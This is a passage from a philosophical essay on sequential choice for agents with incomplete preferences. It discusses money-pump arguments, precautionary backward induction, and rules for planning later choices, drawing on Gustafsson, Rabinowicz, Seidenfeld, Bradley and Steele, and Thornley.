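The most obvious source for the probabilities is the agent's record of past choices. Economists have also modeled agents that anticipate their own varying choices. In Ahn and Sarver's *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (2013), an agent first chooses between menus and later chooses randomly from the menu it has. The paper gives conditions under which the agent's choice of menu reflects a correct view of how it will choose later. Dean and McNeill (2014), in a paper with the same main title, tested the model on subjects who chose between menus of work contracts and then decided how much work to do. Of these subjects, 48% strictly preferred flexibility, and the model described the relationship between the two stages well.

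This suggests that people can have some idea of how they will choose. But Ahn and Sarver explain the randomness by supposing that the agent's tastes vary with its state of mind, and that in each state they determine what it likes best. An agent that arrives at node 2 with a gap isn't in any such state. It could still use the method's frequencies, and treat having taken B in three cases out of ten as grounds for a credence near 0.3 that it will take B.

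Mahtani (2016) gives a reason for caution in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, arguing that people who have a range of probabilities for a claim, instead of a single one, bet unstably when the odds fall inside that range. She compares them to someone who glimpses a large jar of sweets and is asked whether it holds at least 150. That person might toss a coin, go by a feeling, or be swayed by something irrelevant in the room, and could easily have answered differently. Someone might accept a pair of bets at ten o'clock and refuse the same pair five minutes later. Mahtani concludes that neither the agent nor an onlooker who knows all the agent's evidence and preferences can reliably predict what the agent will do.

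The chance-node procedure needs only a probability, so an agent can use it without reliably predicting which option it will take. It may know, for example, only that it takes B about a third of the time. But that frequency may not last. If the agent's surroundings or mood influenced its earlier choices, those choices are good evidence only when the influences are similar again.

A known habit of breaking ties would give a sharper answer. Suppose the agent always takes whichever permitted option comes first on a list. If A− comes first, p is 0 and the agent should stop. If B comes first, p is 1, and going on amounts to choosing B, so the agent has the gap between A and B that it started with. (Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, denies that certainty about a tie-breaker helps.)

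An agent with neither a record nor a habit might divide its credence equally among its later options. Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, considers having the agent regard equally attractive later moves as equally likely until it reaches the node. In the two-node example this gives p = 0.5, and the agent may go on. But the result depends on how the agent counts its options. If A− came in six colours, there would be seven options at node 2, so the agent's credence in B would fall to 1/7 and it would have to stop, even if it didn't care about colour.

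Finally, the agent may think that its evidence doesn't support an exact credence and use an interval instead, say from 0.1 to 0.9. It then prefers an option only if that option scores higher for every combination of a weight and a credence. At a weight of 0.4 and a credence of 0.9, going on scores 5.76 and stopping scores 4. At a weight of 0.6, stopping scores higher for every credence. The gap at node 1 therefore remains, as it would for any interval that extended above 1/6, including the interval from 0 to 1 (complete ignorance). The agent prefers to stop only if the whole interval lies below 1/6, so it often needs to know only whether it is very likely to take A−, and can do without a precise estimate.

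### Whether it is a fault to permit A−

An agent with a credence of 0.5 may go on, even though it estimates an even chance of ending up with A− after turning down A. The agent itself chooses between A− and B at node 2 and could take B, but while planning it treats that choice as a matter of chance. If a coin really decided the outcome, it would be hard to object to the agent's ending up with A−, because the agent would have lost a gamble that its preferences permitted.

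Going on with a credence of 0.5 also gives the agent a worse lottery, at every weight, than it would have available if it could rely on itself to take B at node 2. In that case, it could toss a coin at node 1, stop with A on heads, and go on to B on tails. This would score 5 at every weight, while the lottery it accepts scores between 4.7 and 4.8.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, treats this permissiveness as a serious fault. In his example, as Mahtani presents it, an agent knows that someone will offer it two bets on the same claim, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. If the agent's probability for the claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of the first bet ranges from −$5 to $12.50,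 and that of the second from −$7.50 to $10. A permissive rule then lets the agent refuse each bet, and so refuse both and get nothing. Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have exact probabilities. Mahtani agrees that refusing both bets would be irrational, but she thinks the defender of imprecise probabilities may still have a reply, though one with a drawback.

Assigning credences to its own later choice doesn't help the agent in Elga's example. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to accept the second bet whatever it does about the first, the second bet adds the same amount to the expected value of accepting the first bet as to that of refusing it. These amounts cancel, so the agent compares the first bet alone with no bet, and it may refuse. It may then refuse the second bet too.

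A defender of the procedure can reply that it permits a bad result but doesn't require one. The agent may always stop at node 1, so the procedure never obliges it to risk A−. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) make a stronger charge against agents who are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they prefer known odds to unknown ones. They argue that under general conditions such agents will give up, for no gain, something they could have kept without losing anything else. An agent with a gap might do this too, but it doesn't have to.

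With this procedure, the agent can work out the risk of ending up with A−, and the procedure forbids going on when that risk is above 5/6. It offers no protection when the risk is lower. Anyone who agrees with Elga that a rule of rationality should exclude such losses altogether will regard that as a failure.

### Planning without a credence

Bradley and Steele's account of sophisticated choice doesn't require the agent to assign probabilities to its later choices. As in Levi's treatment, the agent's options are only the acts it can perform now, and its later choices are part of the state of the world, like the result of a coin toss that selects an urn. The agent uses its decision rule to predict each later choice, takes the predictions as fixed, and then draws up an ordinary table with its present acts as rows and the possible states as columns.

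When the rule picks one option at each later node, every cell of the table contains one outcome. In the simple urn example, the row for learning contains 3 in one column and 0 in the other. Bradley and Steele note that this assumes the agent's later self will be rational and have beliefs and desires that agree with its present ones.

When the rule permits several later options, the cell contains a set. Bradley and Steele illustrate this with a harder urn case. Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how many of each colour are in each urn. A fair coin selects an urn, and a bet on black again wins 3 or loses 1. Before deciding whether to bet, the agent can learn which urn the coin selected or pay a small amount δ not to learn.

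Without learning, the agent gives black a probability of 0.5, so it would bet, and not learning is worth 1 − δ. If it learns that the urn is X, its probability for black spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1, because X might contain any number of black marbles. The bet could then be worth anything from −1 to 3, and maximality permits both betting and declining. The same happens if it learns that the urn is Y.

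On the agent's imaginary committee, Mrs Black is certain that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White is certain that they are all in Y. If Mrs Black controlled the later choice, she would bet on X and decline to bet on Y, and learning would be worth 1.5 to her, as in the simple example. Mr White would do the opposite and would also expect 1.5. Bradley and Steele argue that the two agree only that learning would be best if the later choice were their own, not that it is best, because neither of them controls that choice.

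Mrs Black should therefore value learning as follows:

- If the urn is X, the committee will either bet, which is worth 3 to her, or decline, which is worth 0.
- If the urn is Y, it will either bet, which is worth −1 to her, or decline, which is worth 0.
- Each urn has a probability of 0.5. Halving the values and adding them in every combination gives the set {−0.5, 0, 1, 1.5}.

Bradley and Steele's test, known as interval dominance, compares one act's worst value with the other's best. For a small payment, 1 − δ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so neither act beats the other for Mrs Black, and the committee may therefore either learn or pay not to learn.

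The members could better predict the committee's choice if they knew how it settled its disagreements. If it always chose the option with the highest minimum expected value, they would expect it to decline the bet on either urn. Learning would then be worth 0, and they would all rather pay, as long as δ was below 1. Knowing the committee's rule would help its members in the same way that knowing its own tie-breaking habit helps an agent at node 1.

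Bradley and Steele defend their rule as the most permissive plausible one. If even this rule required an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, any stricter rule would require it too. They prove that their rule never requires this. Each member's set of values for learning includes the value she would get if she alone made the later choice, which is at least as high as the value of not learning.

Bradley and Steele's answer has the same effect as considering every credence from 0 to 1, separately for each later node. Using a single credence instead can lead to a worse result. Suppose every member assigns a probability of 0.5 to the committee's betting, whichever urn it turns out to be. Learning is then worth 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5 to Mrs Black. It is worth the same to Mr White and every member in between, because each thinks that X and Y together contain ten black marbles. Not learning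 is worth 1 − δ, so the whole committee would prefer to pay any δ below 0.5 to avoid the evidence. Treating the later choice as a coin toss would therefore *require* the agent to pay to avoid the evidence, which Bradley and Steele's rule only permits.

In other cases a credence does better. Suppose node 1 offers two routes. The first leads to the usual choice between A− and B, and the second leads to the same choice with an extra 0.1 units of each good, whichever option the agent takes. If the agent expects to take B with the same probability on both routes, the second route scores 0.1 more at every weight, and the agent prefers it. Under interval dominance, the agent has no such preference. At a weight of 0.4, the worst result of the second route scores 3.7 and the best result of the first scores 6, so the agent may take the first route. It could rule this out only by assuming that it would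 choose the same way on both routes, and Bradley and Steele's rule doesn't include that assumption.

### Giving up ordering or giving up independence

An older argument about preference gaps also centres on how to model a later choice between several permitted options. The axioms of expected utility theory include ordering, which requires a complete and transitive ranking, and independence. Independence requires that an agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a lottery between X and some third outcome Z to a lottery between Y and Z with the same odds. The agent in the two-node example violates ordering, but it satisfies independence because it calculates expected scores in the usual way at each weight.

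Many decision theorists have instead tried keeping ordering and giving up independence. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, argued that this is the worse option. According to the *Editors' Note* on the discussion, he thought giving up independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequences of choices, and that Levi's way of giving up ordering doesn't. Edward McClennen preferred to give up independence, and Hammond opposed any weakening of the theory. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld regard independence as necessary to prevent a form of sure loss in sequential problems.

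Rabinowicz explains the argument with a pattern of preferences from the economist Maurice Allais. Let X be $1 million for certain, Y a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and Z nothing. Many people prefer X to Y because they want to be sure of the money. But if they get X or Y with a probability of only 11%, and Z otherwise, they are choosing between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many of them then prefer the 10% chance of $5 million, which violates independence.

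In an example that Rabinowicz adapts from Seidenfeld, such an agent can go up or down. Whichever way it goes, there is an 11% chance that it will then have a choice to make, and otherwise it gets nothing. If it goes up, the choice is between X and Y. If it goes down, the choice is between Y and nothing. Going down also costs a small fee. The agent reasons backward:

1. If it goes up and has to choose, it will take X. Going up therefore amounts to an 11% chance of $1 million.
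2. If it goes down and has to choose, it will take Y. Going down therefore amounts to a 10% chance of $5 million, minus the fee.
3. It prefers the second prospect, so it goes down.

If we replace Y on the lower branch with a sum of money the agent likes exactly as much, perhaps $600,000 or $700,000, going down amounts to an 11% chance of that sum, minus the fee. That is clearly worse than an 11% chance of $1 million, so the agent goes up instead. Swapping a later option for an equally good one has changed its first choice. Seidenfeld held that a coherent agent's choice of plan shouldn't change in this way, a principle he called dynamic substitution.

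McClennen objected that this begs the question. Someone who rejects independence already denies that swapping equally good prizes in a lottery leaves its value unchanged, so he saw no reason for her to accept the same principle for choice nodes, known as dynamic substitution. Seidenfeld replied with a proof that considers two plans that differ only at one later node, where they select different but equally good options, and a third plan that is worse than both. Since both options are permitted at the later node, he argued, both plans are permitted at the start. If preferences are ordered, the agent must then be indifferent between the two plans, and dynamic substitution follows.

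Rabinowicz, whose Swedish article draws on his *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), thinks that the proof fails. In his counterexample there is an 11% chance that the agent will choose between Y and its cash equivalent. At that node it likes them equally. At the start, though, it prefers the plan of taking Y to the plan of taking the cash, because a 10% chance of $5 million appeals to it more than an 11% chance of a much smaller sum. Whether both plans are permitted depends on what the agent assumes about a later choice between equally good options, and Rabinowicz considers three possibilities:

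- **The agent will follow its plan unless it has a reason not to.** It could then carry out either plan, and it chooses the one with Y. The other plan isn't permitted, so the proof fails at its first step.
- **The agent is equally likely to choose either option.** It can't expect to carry out either plan, so neither is permitted. All it can decide on is to go ahead and then do one thing or the other. The proof fails at the same step.
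- **A plan is available if the agent might carry it out.** Rabinowicz would then value a plan by what is likely to happen if the agent starts on it. Both plans lead to the same lottery, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 5.5% chance of the cash, so both are permitted and the first step works. But the value of a plan now depends on which other plans are available. If someone removes Y from the later node, the plan of taking the cash suddenly becomes worse. Rabinowicz argues that an agent that values plans like this has no reason to rank them in a single fixed order, as the rest of the proof requires.

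In *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, Seidenfeld (2000) replied that preferences like these can't stay the same throughout the tree. If an agent likes two lotteries equally but prefers a mixture containing one of them to the same mixture containing the other, backward induction must change how the agent ranks the two at certain choice nodes. His proof covered only agents with stable preferences. In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Rabinowicz (2000) answered by clarifying what stability means. Part of the difficulty is that an agent that reliably takes Y because doing so improves its whole plan no longer behaves as if it were indifferent between Y and the cash.

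In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), Katie Steele concludes that the crux of Seidenfeld's argument is different from what others had thought, and much more persuasive. She sees the critical issue as how to model later choices between "indifferent" branches. She also considers how one might resist Seidenfeld's conclusion. Her diagnosis fits Rabinowicz's three cases, in which the proof succeeds or fails depending on what the agent assumes it will do when its preferences leave a later choice open.

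Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, defends independence without relying on ties. His example starts with a coin toss. On heads, the agent chooses between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. On tails, it chooses between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million. An agent with Allais's preferences takes the certain million on heads and the chance of $5 million on tails, even if both are made slightly worse. Before the toss, this plan gives it a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The opposite plan gives the same chances without the slight worsening. Every later choice follows from a strict preference, so the agent doesn't need to predict how it would break a tie.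 Gustafsson notes that he needs notably stronger assumptions to rule out an agent that prefers X to Y but has a gap between the two lotteries that contain them.

Dynamic substitution doesn't directly pose a problem for the agent in the two-node example, because A− and B aren't equally good for it and the principle doesn't cover swapping them. But Rabinowicz's last point applies to any agent that treats its later choice as chance. If node 2 offered only B, this agent could go on. If someone then added A−, and the agent thought it had a 90% chance of taking it, the agent would have to stop, although it would still be free to take B. Rabinowicz remarks that defenders of sophisticated choice have to regard the belief that freedom of choice can never harm a reasonable person as a prejudice.

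## Assuming the worst of the choices left open

An agent that has no credence about its later choice, or doesn't trust the one it has, can plan for the result it would like least. In the two-node example, it would then plan for A−, and so stop with A. Gustafsson makes this a rule and argues that a rational agent must obey it whatever it expects to choose later. He uses the rule as a step in his argument that rational agents have no preference gaps, not as a way for agents to cope with them.

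### The rule and a narrower version of it

Gustafsson defines a rationally allowed outcome of an option as the result of any available plan that begins with that option and contains no irrational choices after it. Under precautionary backward induction, it is irrational to choose X over Y if both of these hold:

- The agent prefers some rationally allowed outcome of Y to some rationally allowed outcome of X.
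- The agent prefers no rationally allowed outcome of X to any rationally allowed outcome of Y.

In the two-node example, the agent gets A if it stops, and can rationally end up with either A− or B if it goes on. It prefers A to A− and does not prefer B to A. Going on could therefore lead to an outcome to which it prefers A, but not to one it prefers to A, so it must stop.

The narrower version, Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, covers only trees of this shape. It requires the agent to choose X at a node when:

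1. the node is a choice between X and a later node;
2. the later node is a choice between X− and Y;
3. X− is a souring of X, and the agent prefers X to X−;
4. the agent does not prefer Y to X−;
5. the agent knows at the first node what decision problem it faces.

All five conditions hold with A as X, A− as X− and B as Y. The fourth has the odd effect that an option much worse than A− would be harmless, because the agent would never take it. If node 2 offered (6,0) in place of A−, the agent would prefer B at every weight and be sure to take it, so it could safely go on.

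Neither version mentions credences. An agent that treats its later choice as a chance event must stop only if its credence in B is below 1/6, whereas a cautious agent must stop even if its credence is 99%. This much caution makes sense for ties. If an agent has the single weight 0.5, A and B both score 5 and A− scores 4.5, so any doubt about taking B brings the score of going on below 5, and the agent should stop. But for the agent with a range of weights, going on with a credence of 0.99 scores about 5.98 at a weight of 0.4, while stopping scores 4. A 1% risk of A− therefore doesn't close the gap between A and B. The rule may appeal to people partly because they picture a gap as a tie.

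The general rule can also favour going on while ignoring the agent's credences. Suppose that stopping brought (0,9) instead of A. The agent prefers B to (0,9) and has a gap between (0,9) and A−, so precautionary backward induction now requires it to go on, even if it is almost certain that it will take A−. On the chance-node method, it would prefer going on only if its credence in taking B were above 3/4. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution does not apply here, since node 2 contains no souring of (0,9). Gustafsson regards the argument for the general rule as slightly less conclusive.

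He uses a third rule, preventative backward induction, for infinite series of trades. It forbids X when X has an allowed outcome that the agent likes less than every allowed outcome of Y. It also requires stopping in the original example, but it doesn't require continuing in the altered one, because the agent doesn't prefer A− to (0,9).

### From a bad sequence to a bad first choice

Suppose the agent goes on and then takes A−. Gustafsson's premise, which he calls the Irrationality of Single Sourings, is that this sequence violates a requirement of rationality, since the agent knew the whole decision tree and still took a souring of something it could have had. The premise doesn't specify which of the two choices was the mistake. Levi, who gives no weight to losses over a series of choices, would presumably reject the premise.

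Rational Decomposition is the principle that an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice if the agent's credences and preferences aren't irrational. Gustafsson's reason for it is that agents act at particular moments. If a ban on the sequence forbade nothing at node 1 or node 2, it could never guide an agent away from completing the sequence.

Rabinowicz has proposed a counterexample that also works with the numbers used here. Going on seems acceptable because B beats A by 6 to 4 at a weight of 0.4. Taking A− seems acceptable because it beats B by 5.4 to 4 at a weight of 0.6. Yet at every weight, the two choices together are worse than stopping. Gustafsson objects that the agent in this example judges each trade as if it were the last. Rabinowicz suggested giving the agent a high but mistaken credence that it would take B. Gustafsson answers that the ban on the sequence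 would still not guide the agent at any moment. This repeats his reason for the principle, so it will probably satisfy only those who already accepted the principle.

Separability clears the choice at node 2. A is out of reach by then, and the agent prefers neither A− nor B, so taking A− can't be irrational. Gustafsson considers a way of denying this, known as forward induction, in which an agent reasons on the assumption that its own past choices were rational. Such an agent would have to take B, because taking A− would turn going on into a mistake. He replies that the lost chance of A is a sunk cost at node 2, and the agent has no reason to care there whether its earlier choice was rational. (Whether a plan made at node 1 would give it a reason to take B is a separate dispute.)

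Considering regret supports the same conclusion. An agent left with A− has reason to regret its choice at node 1, where it turned down something it preferred to A−. It has no reason to regret its second choice, because it didn't prefer the option it turned down there.

So far, the argument shows only that going on is irrational if the agent then takes A−. The last premise, Future-Choice Independence, is that whether a choice is rational may depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what it will in fact do. So going on is also irrational if the agent then takes B. Gustafsson's earlier view conflicts with this premise. In 2016 he argued that taking A− made the earlier choice irrational, but that the agent would have been permitted to go on if it had then taken B. On that view, nothing about the agent or its situation at node 1 settles whether going on is rational.

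### An agent that is certain of B

Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz both raised the case of an agent that knows how it will choose when its preferences leave a choice open. Suppose the agent is certain that it will take B at node 2, perhaps because it always takes the second good in such cases. Going on to node 2 then amounts to choosing B, so the agent seems to have nothing to guard against.

Gustafsson replies that his derivation assumes nothing about the agent's credences, so its premises should be just as plausible when the agent is certain of B. He thinks the objection seems strong because people confuse it with a different one. They may think that an agent that expects to follow a tie-breaking rule would be irrational not to follow it. Taking A− at node 2 would then be irrational, and the derivation would fail. But that view contradicts separability, since the agent's earlier expectation doesn't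 change what it can reach from node 2.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because Future-Choice Independence allows the rationality of going on to depend on the agent's credences. Those credences can be ignored only if the Irrationality of Single Sourings holds whatever they are. An agent might go on with excellent evidence that it will take B and then, to its own surprise, take A−. Its first choice was reasonable on its evidence, and its second went against no preference. Someone could describe the result as bad luck. The Irrationality of Single Sourings rules out that description, because the only knowledge it requires of the agent is knowledge of the tree. Admittedly, "luck" is a strained word for something the agent did itself while B was still available.

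In this tree, unnecessary caution doesn't leave the agent worse off by its own standards, since it doesn't prefer B to A. But the rule makes the agent's choice depend on an option it is certain it won't take.

### When both branches are risky

Precaution protects an agent only if one of its options is safe. The Dual-Souring Money Pump, which Gustafsson takes from Hammond, has no safe option. It uses a fourth outcome, B− = (0,9), which is a souring of B. At node 1 the agent can go up, to a choice between A− and B, or down, to a choice between A and B−. At each of these later nodes, it has a gap between the two options. For example, at a weight of 0.4, A scores 4 and B− scores 5.4, but at a weight of 0.6, A scores 6 and B− scores 3.6.

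Going up might bring A− or B, and going down might bring A or B−. The agent prefers A to A− and B to B−, so either way it may end up with a souring of something it could have had on the other branch. Precautionary backward induction therefore forbids neither option, and Minimal Unidimensional Precaution doesn't apply because neither option at node 1 ends the tree.

Credences about its later choice can give the agent a preference at node 1 when precaution can't. Suppose the agent thinks it will take the second good with probability p whether it goes up or down. Going up then scores p − w more than going down, where w is the weight on the first good. If p is above 0.6, the agent prefers going up at every weight, because it will probably take B there and would probably get only B− if it went down. If p is below 0.4, it prefers going down. The gap at node 1 remains only when p is between 0.4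 and 0.6.

Gustafsson doesn't think this tree is a plausible way to exploit someone. As with the Single-Souring Money Pump, the exploiter may gain nothing. Gustafsson wants a forcing money pump, one in which rationality requires the agent to go along with the scheme at every step.

### When caution has a price

In the Precaution Money Pump, the agent's caution causes its loss. The agent starts with A and knows that it will receive up to four offers. If it accepts any of the first three, it gets no further offers.

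- At node 1 it can take A− = (9,0) or refuse.
- At node 2 it can take A−− = (8,0) or refuse.
- At node 3 it can take B = (0,10) or refuse.
- At node 4 it can keep A = (10,0) or take B− = (0,9).

A−− is a souring of A−. It scores 3.2 against 6 for B at a weight of 0.4 and 4.8 against 4 at a weight of 0.6, so the agent has a gap between those two as well. Working backwards with the precautionary rule gives:

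| Node | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B− | A | Either |
| 3 | B | A or B− | Accept |
| 2 | A−− | B | Either |
| 1 | A− | A−− or B | Accept |

At node 3, refusing might lead to B−, which the agent likes less than B, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B, so it must accept B. At node 2, the choice is then between A−− and B, and the agent may take either. At node 1, refusing might lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and the agent prefers neither A−− nor B to A−, so it must accept the first offer. The cautious agent ends up with nine units of the first good, although it could have kept all ten by refusing the first three offers and choosing A at node 4.

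Minimal Unidimensional Precaution leads to the same result once the agent predicts that it will take B at node 3. If the agent has suitable preferences, Gustafsson can also extend the tree backwards by adding rounds with gradually smaller payments, so that the agent pays a large sum at the start to avoid them all.

He concludes that the preferences are at fault. He assumes that an agent violates a requirement of rationality if it knows the whole tree and still pays for something it could have kept for free. He also assumes that rationality rules out, in every situation, any preferences that would force an agent to violate such a requirement in some possible situation. Gaps would then be irrational even for an agent that never meets an exploiter. But a defender of gaps can use the same tree to argue against precaution, because the agent loses a unit only by following a rule that made it guard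 against choices it was free not to make.

### How much the result depends on pessimism

To see how much work the fear does, grant that the agent is certain to take B at node 3, and let r be its credence that it will refuse A−− at node 2. Refusing the first offer then scores

10r(1−w) + 8(1−r)w,

while accepting it scores 9w. At a weight of 0.4, refusing scores 3.2 + 2.8r and accepting scores 3.6, so refusing is ahead once r is above 1/7. At a weight of 0.6, accepting is ahead whatever r is. With r above 1/7, the agent therefore has a gap at node 1 and may refuse A−. It prefers to pay only if it is more than about 86% sure that it would otherwise accept A−−, an offer it could simply turn down.

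The prediction that the agent will take B at node 3 also assumes the worst about its choice at node 4. At a weight of 0.6, B scores 4, while continuing to node 4 scores 3.6 + 2.4s, where s is the agent's credence that it will choose A there rather than B−. If s is above 1/6, continuing scores higher than B at that weight, so the agent no longer has to accept B.

An agent with a settled habit of refusing trades it doesn't prefer would go through all four nodes and keep A, without ever acting against a preference at the moment of choice. On Gustafsson's view, it would still choose irrationally at node 3, even if it were certain of keeping A at node 4, because someone in its position might take B−. The known-tie-breaker objection is more damaging here than in the two-node example, because an agent that gives up its habit in this tree gets A− instead of A, whereas in the two-node example it gets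 A instead of B, which it doesn't prefer to A.

### Reasoning about nodes one should never reach

Backward induction raises another difficulty, which doesn't depend on gaps. If rationality requires the agent to accept the first offer, it can reach nodes 2, 3 and 4 only after an irrational choice, so it's unclear why it should expect to choose rationally there. The economist Ken Binmore complained that backward induction depends on this expectation.

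Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the assumption by using what they call BI-terminating decision problems, in which every choice that backward induction prescribes ends the tree. The agent then needs to choose rationally, and to trust itself to do so, only at nodes it can reach without an irrational choice.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue in this way against agents that treat known and unknown odds differently. They first show that such an agent will sometimes prefer X to Y now, yet find Y at least as good as X whichever answer it gets to some question. They then give it X−, a slightly soured X, and two options. It can pay a small penalty and leave with X−−, or it can refuse, learn the answer, and choose between X− and Y. The argument is a proof by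 contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent refuses to pay. Since it chooses rationally at the first node, it can reach the later nodes without having made an irrational choice.
2. It will therefore choose rationally there too. After learning the answer it will prefer Y to X−, so it will take Y.
3. It foresees this. At the first node it prefers X−− to Y, so it pays, which contradicts the supposition.

So the agent pays even though it could have kept X− for free, and no step of the argument concerns what it would do after a mistake. Elga and Gustafsson assume complete preferences, so the agent never has to predict how it will choose between options its preferences don't rank, and it needs no precautionary rule. Their result therefore doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences must assume the worst.

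The Precaution Money Pump isn't BI-terminating, because the agent may refuse at node 2 and would then face node 3. Gustafsson closes off the later nodes one at a time:

1. Suppose the agent could reach node 4 without an irrational choice. It might then take either A or B−, so by precaution it was irrational to refuse B at node 3. But it can't reach node 4 without refusing B.
2. Suppose it could reach node 3 without an irrational choice. By step 1, it would be irrational to refuse B there, so it would accept. Node 2 would then leave A−− and B open, and by precaution it was irrational to refuse A− at node 1. But it can't reach node 3 without refusing A−.
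3. Suppose it could reach node 2 without an irrational choice. By step 2, it would be irrational to refuse A−− there, so it would accept. Refusing A− would then simply have been a choice of A−− over A−, which is irrational.

Refusing A− is therefore irrational in every case. This deals with Binmore's complaint, but the first two steps still depend on precaution. Someone who thinks an agent may run a small risk of B− at node 3 can reject the first step.

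### Kinder assumptions about later selves

Economists have studied other assumptions about choices that preferences don't settle, some of them far more optimistic. One comes from Robert Strotz's work on people whose tastes change over time. As Siniscalchi explains in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (2010), Strotz's consistent planner picks the best plan among those it would not later abandon. Consistent planning is backward induction with an added rule for ties. When the later self is indifferent between options, the earlier self expects it to choose the one the earlier self likes best.

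For example, suppose an agent has a weight of 0.4 at node 1 and will have a weight of 10/19 at node 2, where A− and B will score the same. At node 1, it gives B a score of 6, A− a score of 3.6, and stopping a score of 4. A consistent planner assumes that its later self, being indifferent, will take B, so it goes on to node 2.

This rule gives no answer at a preference gap if the earlier self has the same gap. At node 1 the agent prefers neither A− nor B, just as it will at node 2, so it has no preference between them for its later self to follow. The earlier self does prefer A to A−, so it could reject the plan of going on to node 2 and taking A−. But then it is comparing whole plans, and it needs some reason to expect its later self to follow the plan it chooses.

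Siniscalchi also separates foresight from tie-breaking. His condition for a sophisticated agent doesn't restrict how it values a node with several best options, and he adds the tie-breaking assumption as a separate axiom. He finds that combining the two in one condition would, for nearly all the standard models, rule out common preferences for known over unknown odds. An agent can therefore predict all its later preferences correctly and still need a further assumption about what it will do when those preferences leave the choice open.

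Ke (2019), in *Boundedly rational backward induction*, describes a whole range of such assumptions. His agent foresees a fixed number of stages perfectly. Beyond them, it values a later node with n branches worth u₁ to uₙ as

f⁻¹((f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ)) / n).

If f(u) = u, the formula gives the ordinary average. Other choices of f move the value towards the best or worst branch, and the more concave f is, the more the agent avoids nodes with bad branches. Ke interprets the formula in two ways. The agent may have only a vague idea of distant choices. Or it may know the tree but not trust its later selves, so it treats them as choosing at random with equal probabilities, and f measures how much it dislikes that unpredictability.

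Ke assumes complete preferences, but one can apply his formula to the two-node example separately at each weight, with an agent that foresees only one stage:

| How the agent values node 2 | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.6 | Choice at node 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result | 6.0 | 5.4 | Either |
| Average | 4.8 | 4.7 | Either |
| Average with f(u) = −1/u | 4.5 | 4.6 | Either |
| Worst result | 3.6 | 4.0 | Stop |
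| (Stopping, for comparison) | 4.0 | 6.0 | |

An agent with the function f(u) = −1/u markedly dislikes unpredictability, yet it may still go on. It must stop only if it is close to the worst-case end of the range.

Ke's agent also differs from one with a gap because its doubts about itself disappear once the choice is near enough. In one of his examples, the agent expects to choose between 2 and a further node with branches worth 0, 1.5 and 3. From a distance it values that node at the average, 1.5, and plans to take 2. When it gets closer, it sees that it can have 3 and takes it. An agent with a gap finds no best option at node 2 of the two-node example, even when it looks closely.

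### Pessimism about the world

Assuming the worst about one's own choice is easily confused with a better-known kind of caution, assuming the worst about facts one doesn't know. Siniscalchi gives an example of an agent that assumes the worst about such facts but predicts its own choice with complete confidence.

An urn holds 30 amber balls and 60 others that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent can take either a safe option or a contingent bet. Both pay 1 if the ball is green. If it isn't, the safe option pays ½. With the contingent bet, the agent learns that the ball isn't green and then bets on amber or blue, winning 1 if it is right. The agent values each option at the lowest expected payoff that any possible mix of balls would give.

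Beforehand, the plan of betting on blue looks best because it pays if the ball is blue or green, which has a chance of 2/3 whatever the mix. The safe option is worth ½, its value if there are no green balls, and the plan of betting on amber is worth 1/3. But once the agent learns that the ball isn't green, it will bet on amber, because the chance of amber is at least 1/3 and the chance of blue might be 0. The agent foresees this, so it values the contingent bet at 1/3 and takes the safe option.

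This agent is as pessimistic as it can be about the urn, but its preferences at the later node are definite, so it doesn't need to guess what it will do. In the two-node example, the agent knows every fact about its options and is cautious only about whether it will take A− or B.

The two kinds of caution also call for different remedies. The agent with the urn could stop being cautious if someone counted the balls, but it can't change how many are blue. The agent at node 1 has nothing left to learn about A− or B, but since it will also make the choice at node 2, it may be able to decide now what it will do there.

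## Deciding the later choice in advance by comparing whole plans

An agent that decides at node 1 what it will do at node 2 doesn't need to predict its later choice. It lists every available plan, compares their results as if making a single choice, and adopts a plan to which it prefers no other. The two-node example has three plans: stop with A, go on and take B, or go on and take A−. The agent rejects only the last, because it prefers A to A−.

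Comparing whole plans rules out A− outright but leaves B available. Assuming the worst rules out B as well, and treating the later choice as chance doesn't rule out A− outright. The agent still has to take B when it reaches node 2, even though it doesn't prefer B to A− there. I assume below that it will, and whether it would have a reason to is a separate dispute.

### Two rules for choosing among plans

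The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes what he calls the Caprice Rule. He states it for an agent with several utility functions, which in the running example are the scores at the different weights:

1. Don't make a sequence of choices if another available sequence has a result that scores at least as high on every utility function and higher on at least one.
2. Choose arbitrarily among the sequences that remain.

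In the two-node example, the rule excludes going on and taking A−. Thornley concludes that an agent following the rule never settles for something it likes less than an option it turned down earlier or one it could still reach.

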